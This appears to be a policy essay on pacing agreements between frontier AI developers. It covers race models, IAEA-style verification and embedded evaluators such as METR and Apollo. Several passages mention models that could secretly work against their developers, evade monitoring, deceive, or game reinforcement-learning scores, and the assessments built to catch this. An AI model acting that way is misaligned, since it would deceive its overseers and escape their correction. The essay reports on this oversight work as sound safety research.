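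The example is too pessimistic in leaving out catastrophe. Cheating, or the race that follows, might cause a disaster that destroys the cheating company's own business. But the example is too optimistic in assuming that the other companies always recognise a breach and never mistake innocent conduct for one. It also assumes that they will start racing when they find a breach, although racing would endanger them too, and the threat of a race will not deter a company that expects the others to forgive it.

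### Danger, detection and trust

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyzes a game in which two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Once the leading model gets ahead of that knowledge, a disaster can happen at any moment and would end both firms' profits.

If the danger is small compared with the profit from moving ahead, the firms race. If it is very large, endless racing is no longer stable, because the leader gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does. At levels of danger in between, either racing or pacing can be stable. Both firms would prefer to pace, but neither can bring that about alone. In one numerical example, a leader whose rival always races expects 0.3448 per unit of its starting profit if it races too, and 0.3396 if it slows down until the rival catches up. The leader therefore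 races, even though slowing down would reduce its expected payoff by only 1.5%.

The firms in this model can also hide a new system until they release it. In much of the middle range, pacing then lasts only if the delay before rivals can see a new system stays below a certain cutoff. If the delay is longer, a firm that cheats can build so large a lead that its rivals respond too late to deter it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the delay. An evaluator who reports only to the developer's own board would not shorten it, because rivals would still not know about the system.

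Their earlier paper adds distrust to the problem. Each firm suspects that the other may never stop, whatever the danger. If the suspicion is strong enough, both race until disaster strikes. If it is moderate, better monitoring can at first make matters worse, because each firm would rather wait for proof that its rival has stopped than stop first. Stopping first becomes safe again only when detection is very fast. Evaluators would therefore help most if the companies also agreed on a common date for slowing down, so that nobody had to go first.

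### How many companies an agreement can hold

The economist Scott Barrett explained in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) why agreements without an outside enforcer often stay small or achieve little. Such an agreement lasts only if no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining.

Suppose ten equal companies each decide how much safety effort to make. Every unit of effort is worth 1 to each of the ten, and an effort of q costs the company that makes it q²/2. A company acting alone makes an effort of 1, because any further effort would cost it more than it gets back. Members of an agreement also count the benefit to one another, so three members make an effort of 3 each, and ten members 10 each.

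| Members | Net gain of each member | Net gain of each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 21.5 |
| 10 | 50 | – |

A company that leaves a group of three gets 11.5 as an outsider, the same as it got as a member, so it has no reason to leave. A fourth company stays out because joining would reduce its payoff from 15.5 to 14. The agreement therefore stops at three members, although each of the ten companies would get 50 if all of them joined. The limit of three depends on the assumed costs. Barrett found that other costs can support larger groups, but mainly where cooperation adds little to what each member would have done anyway.

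A developer outside a pacing agreement benefits from the safety that members provide and can also take their customers. Barrett's model includes only the first of these advantages, so having just three leaders at the AI frontier may be less encouraging than it seems.

The best-known model of an AI race is in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a level of care from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, the fastest team wins, and the chance of avoiding disaster equals the winner's level of care. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model and its three cases, in which teams know no team's capability, only their own, or every team's.

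When the teams in the model know one another's capabilities, the leader chooses a level of care equal to its lead divided by "enmity", a measure of how much the teams mind losing to each other. With a lead of 0.2 and the highest enmity, 1, the level of care is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If the leader were more careful, the second team would reduce its own care to overtake it. Halving the enmity raises the leader's level of care to 0.4 and lowers the chance of disaster to 60%. A windfall clause, a promise to give away much of any enormous profit, would work in a similar way by making victory less valuable.

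Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found in a 2016 model that extra teams can increase the danger, and so can knowing more about rivals' capabilities. The teams in that model choose once and cannot respond to a breach, so they learn only how close the race is. In a repeated game, companies can also use the same information to detect cheating, so the finding does not contradict the case for embedded evaluators.

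Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives illustrative numbers for such a race, from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three competing developers take 18 months, with an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that best served their joint interests, they would take 69 months, and the chance would fall to 6%.

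If only one developer slows to the speed set by the common rule, the others slow down somewhat, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That drop is 27% of the one the common rule achieves, and the developer that slowed gives up much of its chance of winning.

Gan also calculates how much an extra month of delay must reduce the danger before a competing developer will accept it. The required reduction is 5.0% with two developers, 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. Under a common rule, 0.25% would be enough. These percentages measure accumulated hazard, which is close to the probability of catastrophe only when the risk is small. The increase from two developers to four depends on the assumption that a new developer adds nothing to the total danger when everyone moves at the same speed. If each new developer adds danger of its own, individual developers may race less hard as the group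 grows, though the total risk still rose in every case Gan calculated.

The reward for being early matters at least as much as the number of developers. In the main case, a year's head start multiplies a developer's odds of winning by 2.5. If being early counted half as much, the three would put about 8% of their computing into making models more capable, instead of 50%. Anything that lets customers switch easily between models might therefore make a limit easier to keep. But these results are for one scenario. If the assumed chance of catastrophe is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points instead of 69.

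### Investors, contracts and staff

The two companies that have said most about pacing made different decisions about going public. Anthropic's shares began trading in November. Altman told Fortune in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, which he called an "ill-advised moment" because of the safety work ahead (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). OpenAI had the money to wait, having raised $122 billion in March, and in June it had described some of its plans as "likely easier as a private company" (Financial Express, 2026, *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027*). But its finance chief had told staff in August that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027, so it has only postponed the pressure from shareholders.

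Investors buy these shares because they expect much more capable AI. Mint reports that Trump made the point more crudely, asking why the companies wanted rules that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Yet Anthropic sold its shares despite disclosing its training delay, so investors will evidently tolerate a short delay. A joint limit should worry them less than a long delay at one company, because they could see that rivals had accepted the same terms. Amodei made this argument in September, writing that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

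Directors have more legal freedom to slow down than people often suppose. Courts in Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, rarely overrule a decision that directors made honestly and with proper information. Anthropic and OpenAI are also public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. This duty allows caution but does little to compel it, because only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over the balance. Delaware directors can be personally liable for knowingly letting their company break the law, even if the breach was profitable, but they face no such risk for breaking a voluntary commitment.

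Computing contracts are harder to escape. In November 2025, Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In the same month, Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion worth of computing from Microsoft. A developer that had to pay $20 billion a year for chips, whether it used them or not, would waste $5 billion a year if a pacing agreement left a quarter of them idle.

However, the developer could use those chips to serve customers instead. The common rule in Gan's model moves computing from research to customers in this way. The contracts are therefore a stronger reason to keep selling AI than to keep training more capable models. The developer still faces a risk, because it signed the contracts expecting revenue from models that the limit would delay.

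Worried employees give the largest developers a reason to join an agreement and stay in it. On 9 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction by 2030. Amodei's essay appeared three days later. The resignation may have affected its timing, though Altman said that OpenAI had already been discussing pacing for weeks. Employees like those who signed the July statement could also deter secret violations once an agreement begins. A large secret training run needs many people, and any of them could report it, so a company with worried staff has to expect early detection.

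### What the developers have said

The reasons each company gives publicly show how firmly it might hold to a limit. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Altman Says No IPO in 2026, Firm to Prioritize Safety* (2026), Altman cites a risk of "killing everybody" that he finds unacceptable. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Zuckerberg cites public confidence.

| Developer | Public reason to accept limits or controls | Public reservation |
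|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI is speeding up its own development, and a more capable swarm could repeat the July incident on a larger scale | A full pause is infeasible and undesirable, and authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first |
| OpenAI | Nobody should take a 10% chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade | OpenAI cannot risk falling behind |
| Google | Hassabis would support a pause if every rival paused | Google's leaders stress staying at the frontier |
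| xAI | Musk says that Amodei is right | Research is unlikely to slow |
| Meta | People need confidence that the technology works as intended | Regulation would mainly protect the market leaders |

Google's position is the hardest to determine. Hassabis praised Amodei's essay, but Outlook India reports that Google DeepMind does not endorse an industry slowdown and that Google's leadership still emphasises acceleration. Google also stayed out of the Paris Call. Hassabis may be speaking for himself, or the company may support a slowdown only under conditions that nobody has yet met. xAI seems more clearly to favour acceleration, since it raised $20 billion to speed up its work.

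Meta's reason supports audits but not slowing down, because a company can reassure the public about today's model while racing to build the next. Anthropic's reason does support a limit on speed, but Mowshowitz observes that the company only sometimes does the right thing when doing so hurts its own interests.

The form of the limit also affects who would refuse. Suppose a leader has a capability of 100, a follower has 80, and each normally gains 20 a year. If the agreement caps capability at 110 for a year, the leader gains 10 and the follower gains 20, so the gap shrinks from 20 to 10. A follower such as Meta or xAI might gladly sign that, while the leaders would be tempted to leave. If the agreement instead halves everybody's speed, the follower ends the year at 90 and the leader at 110. The gap is still 20, but the follower now needs two years instead of one to reach the leader's current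 level.

Followers are therefore likely to see a speed limit as a way to keep them behind. They may also take more risks than the leaders, judging by the title of a July experiment with human players, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). A cap on capability would be easier for them to accept, but they would have to keep to it after they had caught up and it began to hold them back.

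### What could hold a developer in

Customers could deter developers from neglecting safety. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a market that developers share in proportion to their speed, but where buyers may discover that one ignored safety and stop using its products. A careless developer that is twice as fast as a careful one takes two-thirds of the market instead of half. If we ignore the cost of precautions, cheating stops being profitable once the chance of exposure exceeds one in four. This deterrent only works if buyers care about safety. Nick Reese, a former Homeland Security official, said in the Los Angeles Times article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) that people do not tolerate airline crashes but "do tolerate significant AI failures".

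Governments could buy AI only from developers that accept a limit. In 2025 the Pentagon offered Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. These are small compared with a $122 billion funding round, but a government contract also reassures other buyers. Governments can also use their purchasing to discourage limits. In February 2026 the Pentagon banned Anthropic after the company refused to drop its limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

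Chip and cloud suppliers could do far more damage by withholding computing, but they have their own commercial interests in AI development. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google own parts of Anthropic. Google also competes with Anthropic, so if it cut off Anthropic's computing in the name of safety, a court might reasonably suspect that it meant to hurt a competitor. Suppliers would be more useful if a law specified when they must refuse service, because the decision would no longer depend on their own interests.

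Insurers have mostly tried to avoid covering AI risks. In late 2025, several asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies. Developers can operate without insurance unless a law requires it. If a law did, an insurer could stop a training run by refusing cover, and it would have its own money at stake when judging the danger.

Liability applies to companies whether or not they join an agreement. If a developer estimates a 1% chance each year of causing $50 billion in damage that it would have to pay for, its expected cost is $500 million a year. That could justify a large safety team, but it would not justify giving up $10 billion a year in sales. Liability is an even weaker deterrent for the worst disasters, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns.

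A published limit could make it easier to hold a company that refuses to sign liable, because victims in an American negligence case could cite the limit as evidence of what a careful developer would have done. Signing a weak limit would not guarantee protection from liability. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court decided that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

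Access to a large market is probably the strongest of these levers. If a company caught cheating also loses markets, so that it earns nothing afterwards instead of 6, the lowest discount factor at which it keeps the limit falls from 0.88 to 0.75 in the repeated game with T at 40 and quick detection. This lever can also work quickly. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country and restored it about four weeks later with changes the authority had asked for.

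A developer can also decide that access to a market is not worth complying with its rules. Meta withheld some of its models from the European Union in 2024, citing unpredictable regulation. It could do that because most of its business was elsewhere. An American developer would find it much harder to give up the United States, where it has its headquarters, many of its data centres and a large share of its customers.

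## How the IAEA checks states, and whether AI limits could be checked

The threat of losing markets or chips deters cheating only if someone detects it in time. The IAEA has inspected nuclear sites since the early 1960s, and it sets itself deadlines for detecting cheating, from one month for the most dangerous materials to a year for the least dangerous. An inspector checking AI limits would have to track calculations, which can't be weighed as nuclear material can.

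### How the agency got its authority

In June 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity and could inspect the rest. No country could use a veto to escape punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, wanted the Americans to disarm first, and the plan was never adopted.

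*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look for lessons for AI in nuclear history, several of which discuss this failure. In one, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Moscow saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent. In another, Zaidi and Dafoe also blame excessive secrecy and domestic politics. They add that the shock of the bomb let people discuss, for a few years, ideas that would normally have seemed naive.

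President Eisenhower offered a more modest bargain in his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. Countries would get help with civilian nuclear technology and would let inspectors confirm that they used it peacefully. The IAEA's Statute, which came into force in July 1957, allowed inspections only of projects that the agency had helped or that countries had agreed to place under its control. A country that built its own reactor could therefore keep inspectors out.

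The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in force since 1970, closed most of this gap. Members without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and to put all their nuclear material under the agency's safeguards. In return, they may use civilian nuclear technology, and other members are supposed to help them. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate about disarmament. They let the agency inspect only civilian sites they have offered. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons.

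The treaty applies to private companies through national law. Swedish and European law, for example, require a company that makes reactor fuel in Sweden to keep records and admit inspectors.

### What the inspectors do

If a factory turns plutonium into reactor fuel, its government first gives the IAEA the factory's design and a declaration of all the nuclear material inside. An itemised list follows, with the material's type, quantity, form and exact location, and any changes since the last report (Krawec, 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*).

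Inspectors then check whether the figures add up:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

If the factory starts with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg and ships 100 kg, it should have 320 kg left. If the staff measure 317 kg, 3 kg is missing. It may be stuck in the pipes, the scales may be slightly off, or somebody may have taken it. The agency judges such gaps against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that could be enough for a country to make one bomb.

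| Material | Significant quantity | Time in which the agency aims to detect a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Fresh highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

The deadlines reflect how long a country would need to turn each material into bomb parts. Separated plutonium could take as little as a week or so.

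Accounting alone is not enough at a big plant. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements are off by 1%, the error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. So inspectors also put seals on containers and cameras in storage halls. A broken seal shows them which container to measure again, though it does not prove theft.

During inspections, inspectors count and weigh items and take samples. They also wipe surfaces with cloths, because a few particles can reveal that somebody enriched uranium in a building. In Vienna, analysts compare the results with the government's declaration and with open sources. According to Krawec, a database called the Open Source Information System collects news, scientific articles and company announcements twice a day. Each analyst is responsible for certain countries and spends five minutes to an hour a day checking the entries. Krawec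 thinks the system works because analysts compare separate streams of information, so a false declaration has to agree with all the others to go unnoticed.

If inspectors find a breach, the agency's director general reports it to the 35-country Board of Governors. The Board can tell the country to correct the breach, cut off the agency's help to it and refer it to the UN Security Council. Only the General Conference, in which every member state has a seat, can suspend the country's membership rights, by a two-thirds vote on the Board's recommendation. Wasil (2024) stresses in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* that the agency cannot punish anyone. The Security Council can order sanctions that bind every UN member, but any of its five permanent members can veto them.

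### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Iraq belonged to the treaty and admitted inspectors, who regularly visited its main nuclear site at Tuwaitha in the 1980s and found its declared material in order. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider rights discovered that Iraq had been working on enriching uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings at the same site. The old system checked what Iraq declared and hardly looked for anything else. In 1997 the agency introduced the Additional Protocol, under which countries declare more and inspectors can visit more places, often with 24 hours' notice. A country has to accept the protocol separately, and some have not.

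Detection worked in North Korea. The government declared in 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. The agency's samples pointed to several operations, and therefore to more plutonium. When inspectors demanded access to two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. The Board referred the case to the Security Council in April 1993, but the Council imposed no sanctions. A deal with the United States froze the plutonium programme for eight years. Then North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

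Inspection has had both successes and failures in Iran. An opposition group in exile revealed secret nuclear sites in 2002, and inspectors confirmed that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement. The Security Council imposed sanctions. Under a later deal, which took effect in 2016, Iran accepted limits and much closer inspection in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran gradually abandoned the limits. By June 2025 the agency estimated that Iran had about 441 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. That contains roughly 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. The Board declared Iran in breach on 12 June. Israel attacked the next day, the United States bombed three sites later that month, and the inspectors lost track of the stockpile.

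So inspectors can do excellent work and still not stop a determined government, though they do provide time and evidence. For AI, Iraq is perhaps the most worrying of the three cases, because a developer could also show inspectors a well-run data centre while training the forbidden model elsewhere.

### What could replace each tool

Krawec looks at 24 of the IAEA's tools and asks how hard it would be, technically, institutionally and politically, to create an AI version of each, and how long that would take. She takes no side on whether the world needs an IAEA for AI.

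Krawec rates a public database like the IAEA's open-source system as highly feasible. It could collect model releases, patents, leaks and records of chip shipments, and independent researchers could start it without permission from any government or developer. She rates voluntary reporting as moderately feasible. Countries already send the agency trade data that no agreement requires, and developers could likewise publish incident reports, detailed red-teaming results or summaries of the computing they use. She suggests that developers could form a consortium to agree on what to publish, though she thinks public pressure on each company is more likely to work. She expects companies to report more when a government threatens legislation.

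The nearest AI equivalent to the list of nuclear material would be a confidential inventory of every chip, server and cooling system in a data centre. Krawec rates the feasibility of this as low, because nobody yet has the power to demand it internationally. The table covers the remaining steps of the nuclear system.

| What the IAEA uses | Possible counterpart for AI | Where the likeness breaks down |
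|---|---|---|
| Declaration of all material | Inventory of chips and data centres | Chips also do harmless work, so owning them shows little |
| Material balance | An account of how many hours each chip worked, and for whom | Hours do not show what a chip was computing |
| Seals and cameras | Tamper-evident chips, cameras in server halls | Most existing chips lack the necessary features |
| Surface samples | Satellite and thermal images that estimate a site's power use | Training and serving customers both produce heat |
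| Inspectors | Visits to data centres, embedded evaluators | Inspectors would see valuable trade secrets |
| Board and Security Council | A regulator that can stop a training run | No international body has this power over AI |

Surface sampling is the hardest check to find an AI equivalent for. Enriching uranium leaves particles that an inspector can find years later, but a training run may leave no trace on the hardware once the operator has wiped it. Inspectors would have to watch during the run or rely on logs that nobody could alter afterwards. Belfield also proposes giving each advanced chip a unique number in an international register. Auditors would pick chips at random and ask their owners to produce them. This would expose smuggling, but it wouldn't show what a registered chip had computed.

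### Counting chips while algorithms improve

Tracking computing use works best when the forbidden training runs are very large. The table assumes that a chip can do 10^15 operations a second and that training uses 40% of that. It shows how many such chips a developer would need to run for 90 days, and what share of the available time the run would take up in a data centre with 100,000 of them.

| Size of training run | Chips needed for 90 days | Share of the data centre's time |
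|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | about 32,000 | 32% |
| 10^25 operations | about 3,200 | 3% |
| 10^24 operations | about 320 | 0.3% |

No operator could pass off a third of its data centre as idle, but if the records of chip use are accurate to within 5%, a run of 10^25 operations would fall within the margin of error, just as ten bombs' worth of plutonium falls within a 1% error at a large plant. The developer could also spread the smaller runs over several sites.

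Recent figures from Anthropic therefore pose a problem for anyone who wants to verify limits by counting chips. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that Jared Kaplan disclosed in early December that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and many with far fewer. Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, adds in IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* that some of these models advanced the frontier, and that much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms. In 2024, Belfield thought a run of 2 × 10^29 operations would be possible by 2030, two thousand times his threshold. A developer could hardly hide a run that large, but might not need to hide one that uses fewer than 10^26 operations, because it would fall below the threshold.

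The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that this could undermine some plans for international agreements. These plans assume that researchers can safely publish better algorithms because inspectors will be monitoring every cluster large enough to use them. They fail if smaller, unmonitored clusters are enough. A reply to the post notes that the disclosure covers most Claude models, not all, so the strongest may still have exceeded 10^26.

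A given amount of computing becomes more dangerous every year, while eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in ten years as it is now. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and colleagues, estimated that developers need about six times less computing each year to reach a given capability. At that rate, a model that took 10^26 operations to train would take 10^25 after about fifteen months. After two years, training it in 90 days would take 900 chips instead of 32,000. If the significant quantity of plutonium shrank equally fast, it would fall from 8 kg to 1.3 kg in a year.

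If an agency lowered its threshold each year to keep up with better algorithms, cheating would become harder to distinguish from measurement error. McCandlish himself calls computing an important foundation of AI research, and finding a better algorithm takes many experiments, so a company at the frontier probably still needs many chips. Small followers that copy the algorithm may not need as many. Counting chips could therefore still help verify a short-term agreement among the leaders, but it would be a poor basis for a permanent one.

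### Measuring the model instead

An inspector could also measure the finished model. In November, Jakub Pachocki argued for using perplexity, the score that OpenAI would use for its thresholds, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He also published the company's own figures, expressed as pretraining loss, which fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and have since gone below 0.8.

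Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed this and published Anthropic's figures in return, but he argued that such a limit would miss too much. The number measures a model after pretraining, so it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns by trial and error to write code or solve scientific problems. IT之家 reports the comparison Kaplan drew from OpenAI's models, with scores on an index that combines many capability tests.

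| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also expects developers to game the number, and fears that limiting pretraining alone would push them towards more reinforcement learning. If the scoring in that stage is flawed, a model can learn to raise its score instead of doing what its developers want.

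The number is useful to an inspector because anybody with access to the model and a suitable text can recompute it, without trusting the developer's account of how many chips it used. The text would have to stay secret, because a developer who knew it could train the model on it. Mowshowitz explains in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that developers also split text into pieces differently, so their figures are not directly comparable. Microsoft avoided this problem by using OpenAI's test text and OpenAI's way of splitting it, and reported 0.819 for one of its own models. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested measuring information per byte of text in future, so that companies could compare models however they split the text.

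Kaplan would combine several measures, including general capability scores, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI speeds up research. He would also have developers wait before using a new model to build its successor. Satellites cannot check any of this, so somebody has to be inside the company with access to its unreleased models.

### METR at Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees this kind of access. They received company computers, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without approval, but Anthropic may remove narrow kinds of information only, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how its models work. UA.News' *Anthropic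 grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR may say publicly what sort of information Anthropic removed and whether METR agrees with the removal.

Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, carries out narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them. Evaluators at a level in between see more and can publish without permission. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess. METR takes no payment for its work, but KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that developers give it free use of their models, which it needs for its research.

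Anthropic compared the METR team to the examiners whom regulators station permanently in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that banks get teams of examiners with decades of practice. He says six people cannot audit a frontier developer and will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Bank examiners also work for an authority that can punish the bank, whereas METR can only publish and is at Anthropic by invitation.

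Even so, such a team could check things that nobody outside can see. For example, Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using a new model to build its successor. The promise exempts safety work, and Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work and what counts as capabilities work. An evaluator who could read the records of what the model did in those two weeks could tell whether Anthropic had made that distinction honestly.

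### What METR found, and what it could not publish

METR's first large report on Anthropic came out on 5 November. McCandlish points out in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the work began before the new arrangement and was separate from it. From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied Anthropic's data on training, computing and unreleased models and interviewed its staff.

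METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, though it was very unsure of that figure. It was confident that faster growth in computing was not the cause, so an inspector who counted only chips would have missed the acceleration. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which staff thought the newest model let them work up to twelve times as fast.

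METR also compared Anthropic's August risk report with the internal evidence. KSL quotes METR as saying that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Five days after the review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones. The timing suggests that the review mattered, though Anthropic had already been preparing its own analysis.

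Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which opens by disclosing that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish defends the removals, writing that the details were commercially valuable and would have shown other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk that worried METR. He accepts that the removals make METR's work harder to check.

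He may well be right about the danger, but rivals would then have to trust METR's word before they slowed down too. The IAEA also keeps what it learns about individual plants confidential, and governments accept its conclusions partly because they jointly run it. A small group from different governments, or from rival developers' evaluators, could read the full version of such a report under strict secrecy and say whether the evidence supports its conclusions. Neither Anthropic nor METR has announced anything like this.

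Evaluators would also need to report often. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. At that pace, a yearly report would describe models that the company had long since replaced.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Altman promised in September that OpenAI would give outside evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November.

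| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would catch them (six people, four months) | OpenAI chooses which staff it may interview freely |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the systems that monitor models | Narrower than METR's own proposal for such an assessment |
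| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks (six weeks) | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI shows what an evaluator can negotiate. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo's right to publicly explain the limits of its work is an essential part of the agreement. According to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may remove confidential information, but not findings simply because they make it look bad. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

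Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would discourage employees who have something to report. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

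Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can often approve the members of the assessors' teams. States have a similar power over the IAEA, and Iran used it in 2023 to bar several experienced inspectors. But inspectors can complain to the Board when a state obstructs them. OpenAI's announcement has a section on settling disputes, but no outside authority backs it.

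Goodfire is the least independent of the four. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying it for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He is glad that OpenAI let in good evaluators when nobody forced it to, but thinks the programme does not meet Altman's promise.

An investigation at OpenAI after the July intrusion had already given reason to want more access. Two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit conducted it, and according to Mother Jones, they had two days on site at first and six in total. They had so much to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers.

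### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October, between Altman's promise and the November announcement, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

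Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for outside evaluators who investigated the July intrusion. He says the company objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the messages. A company is entitled to protect its secrets, even from a well-meaning employee. But the three also wrote that they feared OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety, which could be true whoever was right.

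What employees may tell evaluators matters for any system of inspection, because evaluators often learn from staff where to look. Informants revealed Iran's secret nuclear sites before inspectors confirmed them. If employees do not know what they may tell an evaluator, the evaluator sees roughly what management chooses to show. A binding system would need a law that protects these conversations and a published rule about which secrets employees may share.

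Governments can also obtain evidence through lawsuits, because a court can order a company to hand over documents, which none of the four assessors can do. California sued OpenAI in the same week as the company's announcement. The state's attorney general said the July intrusion was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

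### How far the nuclear comparison goes

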